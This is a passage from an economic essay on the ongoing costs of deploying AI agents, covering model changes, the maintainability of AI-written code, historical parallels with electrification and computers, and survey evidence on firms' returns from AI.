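Providers also replace their models with newer versions and eventually withdraw the old ones. Pan and colleagues found that a team's prompts, tests and surrounding software become fitted to how one model behaves, so a newer and better model can break an agent that worked. Some teams keep the old model running beside the new one, but this postpones the work of adapting only until the provider withdraws the old model. Teams that had trained a model on their own data faced the cost of retraining it whenever the version changed, which is one reason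 14 of the 20 teams didn't train their own.

Checking a new model takes time even if nothing is wrong. If a company has experts judge 50 of its outputs at GDPval's figure of $86 each, the check costs $4,300. Changing models twice a year would add $8.60 to the cost of each task for a company that runs 1,000 tasks a year.

When a government changes a tax or a company lowers the amount that needs a manager's approval, someone has to rewrite an AI agent's instructions and test whether the new text has affected anything else. Human clerks also have to learn the new rule, but an email is often enough, and they can ask about unusual cases later.

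Tests become outdated for the same reasons. A test set built from last year's invoices will mark a correct posting as wrong if the rule has since changed, and it contains no examples from a supplier who joined this spring. Building test sets is also slow. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed needed months to collect and label data, and 15 of the 20 had no formal test set. Those 15 relied on user feedback and on comparing versions of the agent in live use, so they would discover a harmful change only after it had reached users.

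### Whether AI-written code costs more to maintain

Much of this maintenance is programming, and companies increasingly have AI write the code. Upkeep costs more if that code is harder to maintain, and researchers have measured its maintainability more carefully than any other part of upkeep.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, the AI code editor used in METR's trial. They identified these projects by a Cursor settings file and dated adoption by the file's first appearance. They then compared each project's development with that of similar projects over the same months, drawing on 1,380 projects without the file.

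In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which examines code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30% and code complexity rose by about 41%, and both increases lasted. A statistical model suggested that the added warnings and complexity slowed later work, which would explain why the early gain faded.

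Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when the models were much weaker. Half had no more than three contributors, and small projects may check code less strictly than companies do. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effects look smaller than they were. Projects also chose whether to adopt Cursor, and some may have done so at the start of a burst of activity that would have ended anyway. Still, a study that stopped after the first month would have reported a huge gain in speed and missed what happened afterward.

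Benchmarks can test newer models under controlled conditions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 36 programming problems, each of which grows in stages. In one, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. In later stages, it extends the tool to support other languages, search by the structure of the code, and correct what the search finds. The agent must build on its own earlier program and never sees the tests. A stage counts as solved only if the program passes every test for that stage and all earlier ones.

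Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models on programming problems divided into a total of 196 stages. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the stages, and no model solved every stage of any problem. The average cost of a stage was 2.2 times higher at the end of a problem than at the beginning. In 77% of runs, the program's complexity became increasingly concentrated in a few overgrown functions. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written projects. When the agents were instructed to write clean code, their initial code was better, but it deteriorated at the same rate and each stage cost 12% more.

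Newer models have hardly improved on the strict score. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3% (32 stages) and GPT-5.6 Sol at 14.3% (28 stages), compared with 29 stages for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $3.84 a stage, compared with $1.51 for GPT-5.5. The strict score is harsh because one early mistake that the agent is never told about can spoil every later stage. GPT-6 Astra passed the tests of the main functions in 69% of stages. A company that told its agent which tests had failed would get better results.

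*SWE-CI* (2026) tests agents on 100 tasks drawn from the histories of real projects. Each task covers an average of 233 days and 71 changes, which the agent works through in dozens of rounds. Engineer's Codex summarises the results for 18 models. Claude Opus was the only model family to get through more than half of the tasks without breaking something that had worked before. Most other models managed this in less than a quarter. Within each company's range, newer models always did better than older ones. The tests date from March 2026, so the best current models may do better.

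None of these studies shows whether the agents struggled because their earlier code was bad or because later tasks are harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these two explanations by giving agents each later task twice, once starting from code that human developers had written for the earlier tasks and once from the agent's own code. They tested five agent systems and two models on their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, which has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects.

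Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own code than when they built on human code. The difference grew to 14 points when all the earlier tests had to pass as well. The main cause was failures left over from earlier tasks. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's own code already failed some earlier test when the next task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and did not already solve the next task, agents did about as well on their own code as on human code. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in favour of their own code, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

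This is encouraging for a company that keeps a good set of tests, because the agent can run them after each change and repair what it has broken. The agents in the study could not do this because the tests were hidden from them. But three tasks are too few for slow deterioration to have much effect, and the human versions of these changes had a median of only 17 lines. Overgrown functions like those in SlopCodeBench may cause problems only after many more changes.

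### What the $40,000 might pay for

If a professional on GDPval's average wage spends an hour each working day supervising the agent, that costs about $13,400 a year. Two model changes, with 50 outputs checked each time, cost $8,600. The remaining $18,000 pays for about 340 hours of repairs, or six and a half hours a week, to handle all changes in the data, the connected software, the rules and the tests.

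If the company doubled its volume to 2,000 similar tasks, most of these costs would stay the same. Fixing a renamed field takes the same time however many invoices there are, and only the cost of handling exceptions would grow in proportion to volume. Upkeep would therefore fall towards $20 per task.

Changing models costs more when the tasks are more varied. If the 1,000 tasks were of twelve kinds and the company checked 50 outputs of each kind, one change of model would cost $51,600. The agent saves $54 per task, or $54,000 a year, so the change would use up nearly all of the savings. The company would have to check far fewer outputs and accept more risk, or keep the old model for as long as the provider allowed.

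## What earlier computer investment cost beyond the computers

Few companies have run AI agents for long, so there is little evidence on their lasting costs. But companies have used computers since the 1950s, and economists have spent decades estimating what those companies paid for besides the machines. Their estimates can help test premises 3 and 4, that the omitted costs are large and that they last.

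In 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the *Solow paradox*.

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives the figures behind the remark. US output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988, and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996. Total factor productivity, which measures output against labour and capital together, grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but by 0.04% from 1966 to 1989. Computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment rose from 0.56% in 1979 to 18.4% in 1992.

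David sorts the explanations into three groups: the statistics might miss the gains, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the gains might need a long and expensive transition. The economist Daniel Sichel argued that people expected too much. Between 1987 and 1993, the stocks of computer hardware and software grew by about 17% and 15% a year, but they earned only about 0.9% and 0.7% of national income. Multiplying each growth rate by its income share and adding the results gives a contribution to growth of roughly 0.26 percentage points a year, which is small compared with what people expected. David accepts the arithmetic but notes that it doesn't explain the collapse in total factor productivity. He favours the third explanation, which he had defended since 1989, and supports it by comparing computers with electric motors.

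### How factories changed to electric motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories worked before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. All the shafts turned all day even if most machines were idle, and a breakdown could stop an entire building.

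Factories began to use electric motors around 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, many factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The last step was *unit drive*, in which each machine had its own motor.

Unit drive paid off mainly because it let owners rebuild the factory, which brought advantages well beyond the savings in fuel. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster, and they could alter one department without shutting down the others.

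| Year | Electric share of power capacity for driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919 in the figures Devine uses, then rose by 52% in the next ten years.

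The long wait was mostly sensible. David and Wright say owners waited largely because they would have lost money by scrapping steam-powered plants that still worked. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional utilities replaced small generators. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds large gains from adoption. It points to finance and infrastructure to explain why many factories still didn't electrify, and a lack of either would have delayed owners even if reorganising their factories had been easy.

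Changes in the labor market also contributed to the productivity surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think such a large surge required both these changes and the redesign of factories around electric power.

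Electric motors also differ from computers in that the new factory buildings that went with them, though expensive, appeared in company accounts. The electric motor is therefore good evidence that a technology can need large complementary investment, but weaker evidence that such investment goes unmeasured.

### Returns that grew over several years

The best evidence on unmeasured spending comes from individual firms. Early research on 60 business units had found no benefit from computers. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) used better data, covering 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994, to test whether firms that added more computers also had faster productivity growth. They measured both changes over periods of different lengths.

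Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost, which is an ordinary return. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the increase to other investments that firms made slowly and the data didn't record, such as new procedures and training. In their view, the long-run figure includes the return on these investments as well. Errors in the computer data could also explain some of the increase, since they distort small yearly changes more than large changes over several years.

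A case in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation* (first circulated as a working paper in 1998) shows why the other investments take time. A maker of medical products bought flexible, computer-controlled machinery to offer more varied goods. Its workers still avoided stopping a machine to change products, a rule that had made sense with the old equipment. They ran the new machines much like the old ones, and half-finished goods piled up. Management eventually moved the machinery to a new site with young employees who had never learned the old habits, and productivity rose sharply.

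The pattern at this one factory also appears in larger samples. In *Intangible Assets*, Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002) cite research that two of them did with Timothy Bresnahan. In that research, firms that combined certain ways of organising work with information technology had significantly higher productivity.

### What investors paid for a dollar of computers

The stock market offers another way to estimate spending that accountants don't record. *Remarks* (Hall, Lev and colleagues, 2005), a set of talks from a conference on measuring capital, includes an explanation of the method and some good reasons to doubt it.

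Suppose researchers compare many firms and estimate

V = b₁K + b₂C + b₃O

where V is a firm's market value, K its ordinary capital, C its computers and O its other recorded assets. If the equation included everything of value, each b should be about 1, because investors have no reason to pay $10 for a machine that a firm could buy for $1. For ordinary capital and other assets, the estimates were indeed close to 1. For computers they ranged from about 4 to 20.

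Brynjolfsson and Hitt conclude that the estimated value of computers includes the value of other assets missing from the equation. If firms spend g dollars on procedures and skills for each dollar of computers, and the market values each of those g dollars at p, then the market value associated with a dollar of computers is b₂ = 1 + gp. An estimate of 10 therefore means that the procedures and skills are worth $9 per dollar of computers. The estimate fell to about 1 for changes over a single year but was again as high as in the original comparison for changes over more than three years, which is consistent with firms building these assets slowly.

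However, the method can't separate g, which measures cost, from p. If gp is 9, firms may have spent $9 on assets worth exactly what they cost, or $3 on assets worth three times as much. Hall takes the second possibility seriously because he finds it "only borderline plausible" that firms invested enough in the 1990s to account for all the extra value. He thinks companies like Dell and Wal-Mart had ideas worth much more than they cost to develop. He also credits part of the extra value to database software, which would appear on a buyer's bill.

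Hall estimated US corporate capital from share and bond prices and got about twice the recorded amount. The same calculation for 1980 gives about half the recorded amount. Unrecorded assets can't have negative value, so market prices must also reflect something else.

Lev, an accounting professor, cites Enron as a warning. The energy company was worth $70 billion in 2000, and commentators described it as rich in intangible assets. In its reports for its last three years, Lev found about $8 billion of investment in physical assets such as power plants and pipelines, but no significant research spending and no mention of training costs. The gap between Enron's market value and its recorded assets came from hype and fraud, so it would have been a mistake to count it as complementary investment.

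The computer estimates are less exposed to this problem than Hall's total, because they compare firms with one another and use data that end in 1997, well before the internet boom peaked. But good management could still produce the same result if well-run companies buy more computers. *Sound business strategies, not information technology, create valuable assets*, a reply to press coverage of Brynjolfsson's theory in 2000, credits strategy with the value he attributed to organisational investment around computers.

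### The bill for business software

Project budgets avoid these difficulties because they record what companies spent. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and David Fitoussi interviewed managers about 91 large business-software projects started since 1997. Such projects include installing *enterprise resource planning* (ERP) systems, which put a company's purchasing, stock, accounts and other records into one shared program. Hardware made up 11% of the initial cost and software 18%. The rest went mostly to redesigning procedures, putting the system into use and training staff.

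Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, put the total cost of a typical ERP installation at about $15 million and the average time at 21 months. If the shares from the 91 projects apply to such an installation, the bill looks like this:

| Part of the cost | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 11% | $1.65 million |
| Software | 18% | $2.70 million |
| Redesign, deployment, training and similar work | 71% | $10.65 million |

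For every dollar it spends on technology, the company spends about $2.45 on other things. Most companies interviewed recorded the hardware as an investment and most of the other work as a current expense, even though new procedures often outlast the machines.

This is the clearest evidence that the costs beyond the technology are large, but premise 3 is about how they compare with the labour a system saves. If the installation saves $5 million a year, it takes three years to pay for itself, rather than the ten months or so you would expect from the hardware and software costs alone. The company should still buy it. Hitt, Wu and Zhou found that firms with ERP systems tended to perform better than others, so these large costs often seem to have been worth paying. The figures therefore support the claim that price lists make computer projects look cheaper and quicker to pay for themselves than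 they are, but they don't show that the hidden costs usually cancelled the savings.

Managers' recollections are an imperfect record of costs, and other data were scarce. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Bresnahan said that economists knew little about what business systems cost. One of his examples was accounts payable, the department that handles supplier invoices.

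### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how productivity statistics are distorted when companies charge this work as a current expense. While firms are building procedures and skills, statisticians count the labour but don't count the procedures and skills as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later, when these assets help produce ordinary goods, statisticians count the extra goods but don't count the assets as inputs, so measured productivity is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

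In a hypothetical company, 100 workers each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them instead redesign procedures and train their colleagues. Their work is worth what they would otherwise have produced, so after two years the company has an unrecorded asset worth $2 million. In the third year, the ten return to their usual jobs, and the new procedures begin adding $500,000 a year to output.

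| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers producing goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Goods produced (measured) | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $10.5 million |
| New procedures created (unmeasured) | $0 | $1.0 million | $0 |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $105,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% for two years, then settles 5% above its starting point. The workers are as productive as before in those two years, because each year they produce $1 million of procedures along with $9 million of goods. The later gain of $500,000 a year is a 25% annual return on the $2 million of lost output, which the company recovers by the end of year 6. A researcher who measured productivity in year 2 would call the project a failure, while one who compared years 2 and 3 would report a 17% increase.

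Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure when adjusted for unrecorded assets related to computer hardware and software.

### Reasons to doubt that hidden investment explains the delay

Growth in US output per hour did recover, to about 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004. Nordhaus (2002) links the investment boom of the 1990s to a burst of invention in the new economy and other sectors. Productivity growth then fell to about 1.3% a year between 2005 and 2016. Syverson (2022), in slides on *The Productivity J-Curve*, notes that growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia, it fell from 2.2% to 1.2% a year.

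This decline is consistent with the J-curve. In the example above, measured productivity rises once and then stays at $105,000, so its growth returns to zero. But the decline is equally consistent with the simpler view that computers had a few very good uses, which companies exhausted within a decade, so productivity totals alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Some economists doubt that the productivity recovery was broad enough to be explained by reorganisation throughout the economy. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that it came mainly from the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. David and Wright found broader gains in the 1920s, when productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. They contrast this with the 1970s and 1980s, when, according to the economist Arnold Harberger, gains came in scattered industries for unrelated reasons.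 Gains could also be concentrated because only some companies made the necessary investments, so Gordon's objection weakens the case for a general productivity boom more than the case for large hidden costs.

The timing is a more serious problem. Total factor productivity growth almost stopped after 1966, but in 1979 computers still supplied barely half a per cent of business equipment services. Even if companies spent ten times as much on procedures and training as on computers, the total would have been too small to cause the early slowdown.

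The later adjustment is also too small to explain the whole Solow paradox. If the entire 15.9% gap had opened in the thirty years after Solow's remark, it would add about 0.5 percentage points a year to growth. By David's figures, total factor productivity growth from 1988 to 1996 was nearly two points below its pace in the post-war boom, so hidden investment might account for about a quarter of the shortfall. The rest needs another explanation, so the size of the paradox is a poor guide to the size of the hidden costs, and the 91 project budgets are better evidence.

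### Whether the costs came back

The cost of an installation ends when the installation is finished, but it returns if the new procedures go out of date or the next technology requires different ones. Both seem to have happened with computers.

Tambe, Hitt and colleagues estimate in *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (2019) that unrecorded assets related to information technology made up about 25% of firms' total assets by 2016. For most of the period they studied, these assets lost value about as fast as research and development does, and the loss appeared to speed up as AI spread. Economists often assume that research and development loses about 15% of its value a year. At that rate, the company in the J-curve example would have to replace $300,000 of its $2 million asset every year, which would permanently take three workers away from producing goods. Measured output per worker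 would settle at $102,000 instead of $105,000.

The cost returns in larger amounts when companies adopt a new technology. Bresnahan and Yin call the work of finding uses for a technology and changing the organisation to suit it *coinvention*. They describe new rounds of coinvention from mainframes to mobile phones, and find that the round beginning when they wrote, with big data and cloud computing, looked much like the earlier ones. This is evidence against the idea that companies learn to adapt once and then do it cheaply. However, they compare the process of adapting more than its cost, and similar work doesn't necessarily cost the same.

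Premise 4 therefore holds up fairly well for computers, though the savings from earlier rounds of investment continued along with the need for more. Companies kept paying because they expected each round to bring something new, much as they pay programmers to improve old software as well as repair it.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Companies often get AI through software they already have. An employee can open a chatbot in a browser or use an assistant that a supplier has added to the company's word processor, without new machines or a 21-month installation. Earlier investment in computers also digitized many of the necessary records. Companies adopting AI therefore avoid part of the earlier cost, but most of that cost was for work that a software update doesn't do, such as changing procedures and training people.

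The personal computer may be a better precedent here than the factory motor. In the 1980s, according to David, companies first used personal computers for whatever was easiest to organise. Documents looked better and individuals could do more on their own, but the way groups worked together changed little. Even a letter came to involve company templates, file servers, backups and somebody to fix the equipment. A technology that needs little reorganisation can spread quickly and still save little labour. An AI assistant that helps a clerk write emails needs little reorganisation, so it is cheap to adopt but leaves the clerk's job mostly as it was.

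In 2000 David expected larger savings once computers in different companies could handle orders, invoices and payments between them, work that still took up a great deal of office time. A quarter of a century later, the finance deployments that Kumar GS and Tanniru described still had to deal with duplicate vendor records and payment terms written as free text, even though the technology for exchanging invoices had existed for years.

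The history can't be used as a timetable for AI. From 1899 to 1914, the capacity of motors that drove machines on the factory floor grew by 26.2% a year relative to all mechanical power in manufacturing. From 1979 to 1997, computers' share of equipment services grew by an estimated 26.4% a year. David warns that such similarities are probably coincidences and that a new technology's path isn't fixed in advance. The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen much faster than electricity prices, and the same objection applies to AI, whose price per task has also dropped quickly. AI can also do some of the programming and data cleaning it needs, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign the factory.

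Electricity and computers are also famous because they succeeded. An early dip in productivity looks the same whether a company is building something valuable or wasting its money, and David acknowledges that firms spend heavily on approaches they later abandon. Tambe and colleagues found that AI raised companies' market values before it raised their revenue or productivity, which shows only that investors expected a payoff.

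The ratios don't carry over either. If a company applied the software projects' ratio of $2.45 per dollar to the larger invoice department's run costs, which come to $10,000 over five years, it would set aside $24,500 for all other costs, but integration alone costs $60,000 in that example. The ratio also rises when computing gets cheaper and the other work doesn't, even though nobody is spending more. A company planning to use AI would do better to estimate the hours of redesign and training directly than to multiply the price of the model.

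## What studies of organisations using AI have found

Studies of organisations that already use AI could show how much of the saving on each task remains after the costs of integration, review and upkeep. But researchers measure different things, and each measure includes only some of these costs.

| What researchers measure | Costs already included | Costs still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time a user saves on a task | The user's own prompting and checking, if they count it | Colleagues' repairs, integration, upkeep, fees |
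| A team's output per hour | The team's own review and corrections | Work by staff outside the team, fees |
| Sales per employee | All staff time, including integration and supervision | Software fees, computing, outside contractors |
| Total factor productivity | Staff, equipment and other recorded inputs | Inputs that the firm's records leave out |
| Profit | Everything the firm pays for | Harm to other people that the firm doesn't pay for |

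A company can correctly find large savings on individual tasks and no change in profit. Profit includes the most costs of any measure, but it also depends on prices, customers and competitors, so changes in profit are the hardest to attribute to AI.

### A support centre where the gains lasted

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet have it. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and the workers decided whether to use them.

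Workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers improved the most, in both speed and quality. The most experienced workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

The workers were serving real customers during normal working hours, so the 15% gain already reflects the time they spent reading and correcting poor suggestions, but not the cost of building and running the assistant. Suppose a support worker costs $40,000 a year and the number of issues stays the same. With 15% more output per hour, 87 people can do the work of 100, which saves about $520,000 a year. If the system cost as much as the full engineering project in Svanberg and colleagues' model, with about $243,000 a year for maintenance, a centre with 100 workers would need more than six years to recover the cost of building it, and a centre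 with 1,000 workers about four months.

Customer support suits AI unusually well because it has many similar cases and good records of past ones. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the narrow settings where researchers have found gains, and describes evidence from other kinds of work as scarce. The AI also only assisted staff, who still dealt with every customer.

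### Danish payroll records

Most office work has no output measure like issues resolved per hour, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used payroll records in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots are especially likely to affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered. The researchers linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't.

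By December 2024, neither comparison showed any effect on pay or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day. Employment of young workers in these occupations had fallen, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not account for the decline.

Chatbots may still have saved time. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated an average saving of 3% in an earlier version of the paper. The researchers would probably have detected a pay rise if employers had passed on the whole saving, but they could have missed a rise half that size. They also couldn't check whether the firms sold more or earned more, because their financial data ended in 2022.

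In the survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent saved time on other work tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks. Fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure time.

AI had created some of the other work. About 8% of users had entirely new tasks because of chatbots where the employer had not promoted them, and about 17% did where the employer had. Roughly 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking quality, ethics or compliance, and about 26% involved fitting chatbots into the workplace. For example, legal professionals wrote rules for using AI, and software developers gave coding assistants feedback and examples from their projects. These tasks are review, supervision and integration work, but the survey counted kinds of task, not hours, so it is unclear how much of the 3% they used up.

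Chatbots created work for some people who had never used one. One in ten teachers who didn't use AI reported new work because of it, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use. An evaluation of how quickly a chatbot writes an essay would miss this work, as would a survey of users only.

Workers used chatbots much more when their employers supported it. Where the employer neither encouraged chatbots nor provided a company version or training, 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer did all three, 93% had tried one, 28% used one daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. These measures may not have caused the whole difference, because employers that took them may have had staff who were already more interested in chatbots. Still, even a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser seems to need some complementary investment.

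### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used some form of AI, 89% of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, and executives expected another 1.4% over the next three years.

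The average is imprecise because executives had to choose from five broad answers. The researchers counted a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, so an executive whose firm had gained 0.5% could only report no gain or a gain that would be counted as 2.5%.

Light use of AI could explain much of the result. US employees in a related survey used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI made those hours 50% more productive, total output would rise by only about 2%, before subtracting any costs.

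The number of firms using AI is uncertain. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of US firms used it, but they note that the US Census Bureau's business survey found 18% in December 2025. Differences in the questions and the mix of firms probably explain much of the gap. Dividing an economy-wide gain by the number of firms using AI would give a gain per firm more than four times larger with the Census figure.

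Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 finance executives about productivity in two ways. When asked directly, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated productivity gains from the answers. These gains were about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The gain executives perceived was therefore two to four times as large as the one calculated from their answers.

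Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably arises because revenue takes time to catch up. Omitted costs could also produce it if executives counted the hours AI saves but not the hours other staff spend checking its work. Later surveys could help separate these explanations, since a delay in revenue should make the gap shrink as AI use matures, while continuing review and upkeep costs would keep it open.

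Many firms have also spent very little. The median firm in this survey planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, and the median workforce was 118 people, which comes to about $300 an employee. The $35,000 is less than the $60,000 integration cost in the invoice example, and it would have to cover every use of AI in the firm. A small effect would not be surprising at that level of spending, however good the models are.

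The most recent large survey is McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), with 1,719 respondents in May and June. Of these, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's profit before interest and tax. The share reporting added profit was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of organisations expanding AI across the business had risen from 38% to 44%.

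Large omitted costs would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Most people know their own work better than their employer's accounts, and a few saved hours may not noticeably change a large company's profits. McKinsey also found that nearly three-quarters of the most successful organisations had fundamentally redesigned their procedures, compared with a quarter of the others. However, McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and well-run companies may both redesign more and earn more.

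One in five respondents to the survey also said operating costs, including the price of running models, had limited their organisation's use of AI, so the run cost isn't always negligible. Forecasts of job losses were too high. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% of those at organisations using AI reported a reduction. Errors in this direction would follow from premise 6, though nobody knows how much benchmark scores influenced the forecasts.

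### Losses and later growth in American factories

McElheran and colleagues have data over a longer period, but for older kinds of AI, such as machine vision and software that predicts when equipment will fail. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey factories about their use of AI in 2021, and linked the answers to official records of each factory's inputs and output. About 23% of factories used some AI. They also used an earlier survey, covering 2017, to follow about 55,000 manufacturing firms.

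Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in the study's index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. This could understate the loss, since well-run factories may be more likely to adopt AI. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something assumed to affect a factory's productivity only by influencing whether it adopts AI. Their variable reflects whether a lack of AI skills had held the factory back. The estimated loss with this method was about 44%.

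That figure applies only to factories whose decision to adopt AI depends on the skills available, and McElheran and colleagues don't regard it as typical. The estimate also depends heavily on its underlying assumption, because factories short of AI skills may differ from others in other ways too.

The direct signs of disruption are more convincing than the 44% figure. Factories that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older factories also dropped management practices that had worked well, which accounts for about half of their productivity loss. McElheran and colleagues conclude that these losses were mainly real, rather than the measurement error that the J-curve model describes. A test of how accurately a camera system spots faulty parts would not measure these losses.

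The growth associated with AI use came later. Among younger factories, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5%.

These results include only businesses that survived, so they make adoption look better than it was on average. Fast growth after a loss may also be only a recovery. The exact date each factory adopted AI is unknown, and the performance data end in 2022, so the results don't show when the average adopter came out ahead. The evidence is mixed for premise 4, which holds that the omitted costs last. Some of the cost seems to have been temporary, at least for the survivors.

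Output per worker was about 40% higher at sites that did not use AI but belonged to firms that used it elsewhere, according to the same instrumental-variable method. The exact size of this gain is as doubtful as that of the 44% loss, but a study of only the factories that installed AI could capture most of the loss and miss some of the gain.

### The claim that 95% of AI projects fail

In August 2025 many news outlets reported that 95% of companies' AI projects were failing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project that develops systems of AI agents. Fortune (2025), which made the report famous, said it was based on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. But according to Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, it was based on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 people and a review of about 300 public AI projects.

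The figure refers to AI tools built or bought for one company's particular work. Of the organisations sampled, 60% had considered such a tool, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. The other 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. As Wiblin points out, a quarter of the organisations that tried a tool succeeded with it.

Even the quarter (5% out of 20%) is very uncertain, because 20% of the 52 organisations is about ten and 5% is two or three. If three succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 1% to 16%, assuming the researchers chose the organisations at random.

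MIT NANDA's report uses its 95% figure in three ways. It gives 95% as the share of organisations that get no return, the share of pilots with no measurable effect on profit or loss, and the share of custom tools that never reach regular use. One company can run many pilots, so there is no reason for these shares to be equal. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the report never shows the data behind the figure. MIT NANDA calls its deployment figures "directionally accurate" and notes that they come from interviews, not company records.

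The test for success was both vague and strict. A tool counted as successful if users or executives had noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The Marketing AI Institute quotes a further condition, that the return was measured at six months. The larger company in the invoice example would show no return at that point, although it recovers its integration cost after fourteen months and then saves money for years.

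Organisations may also have gained returns that they didn't measure. One procurement executive in the report asks how to put a value on helping a team work faster when this doesn't directly raise revenue or cut costs. The 95% figure also excludes ordinary chatbots, although nearly 40% of organisations had deployed them and staff at more than 90% used them for work. Wiblin adds that the report's authors work on the kind of AI agent system it recommends, a conflict of interest that the report doesn't disclose.

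The 95% figure is therefore no use as an estimate of how often AI projects fail. The interviews are more useful as a list of complaints. Users said custom tools needed too much background information each time, repeated mistakes and didn't fit the way they worked. Large companies took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, while the fastest mid-sized ones took about 90 days. These accounts fit the argument about integration costs, but the sample is too small and too loosely described to show how common the problems are.

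### Surveys of abandoned projects

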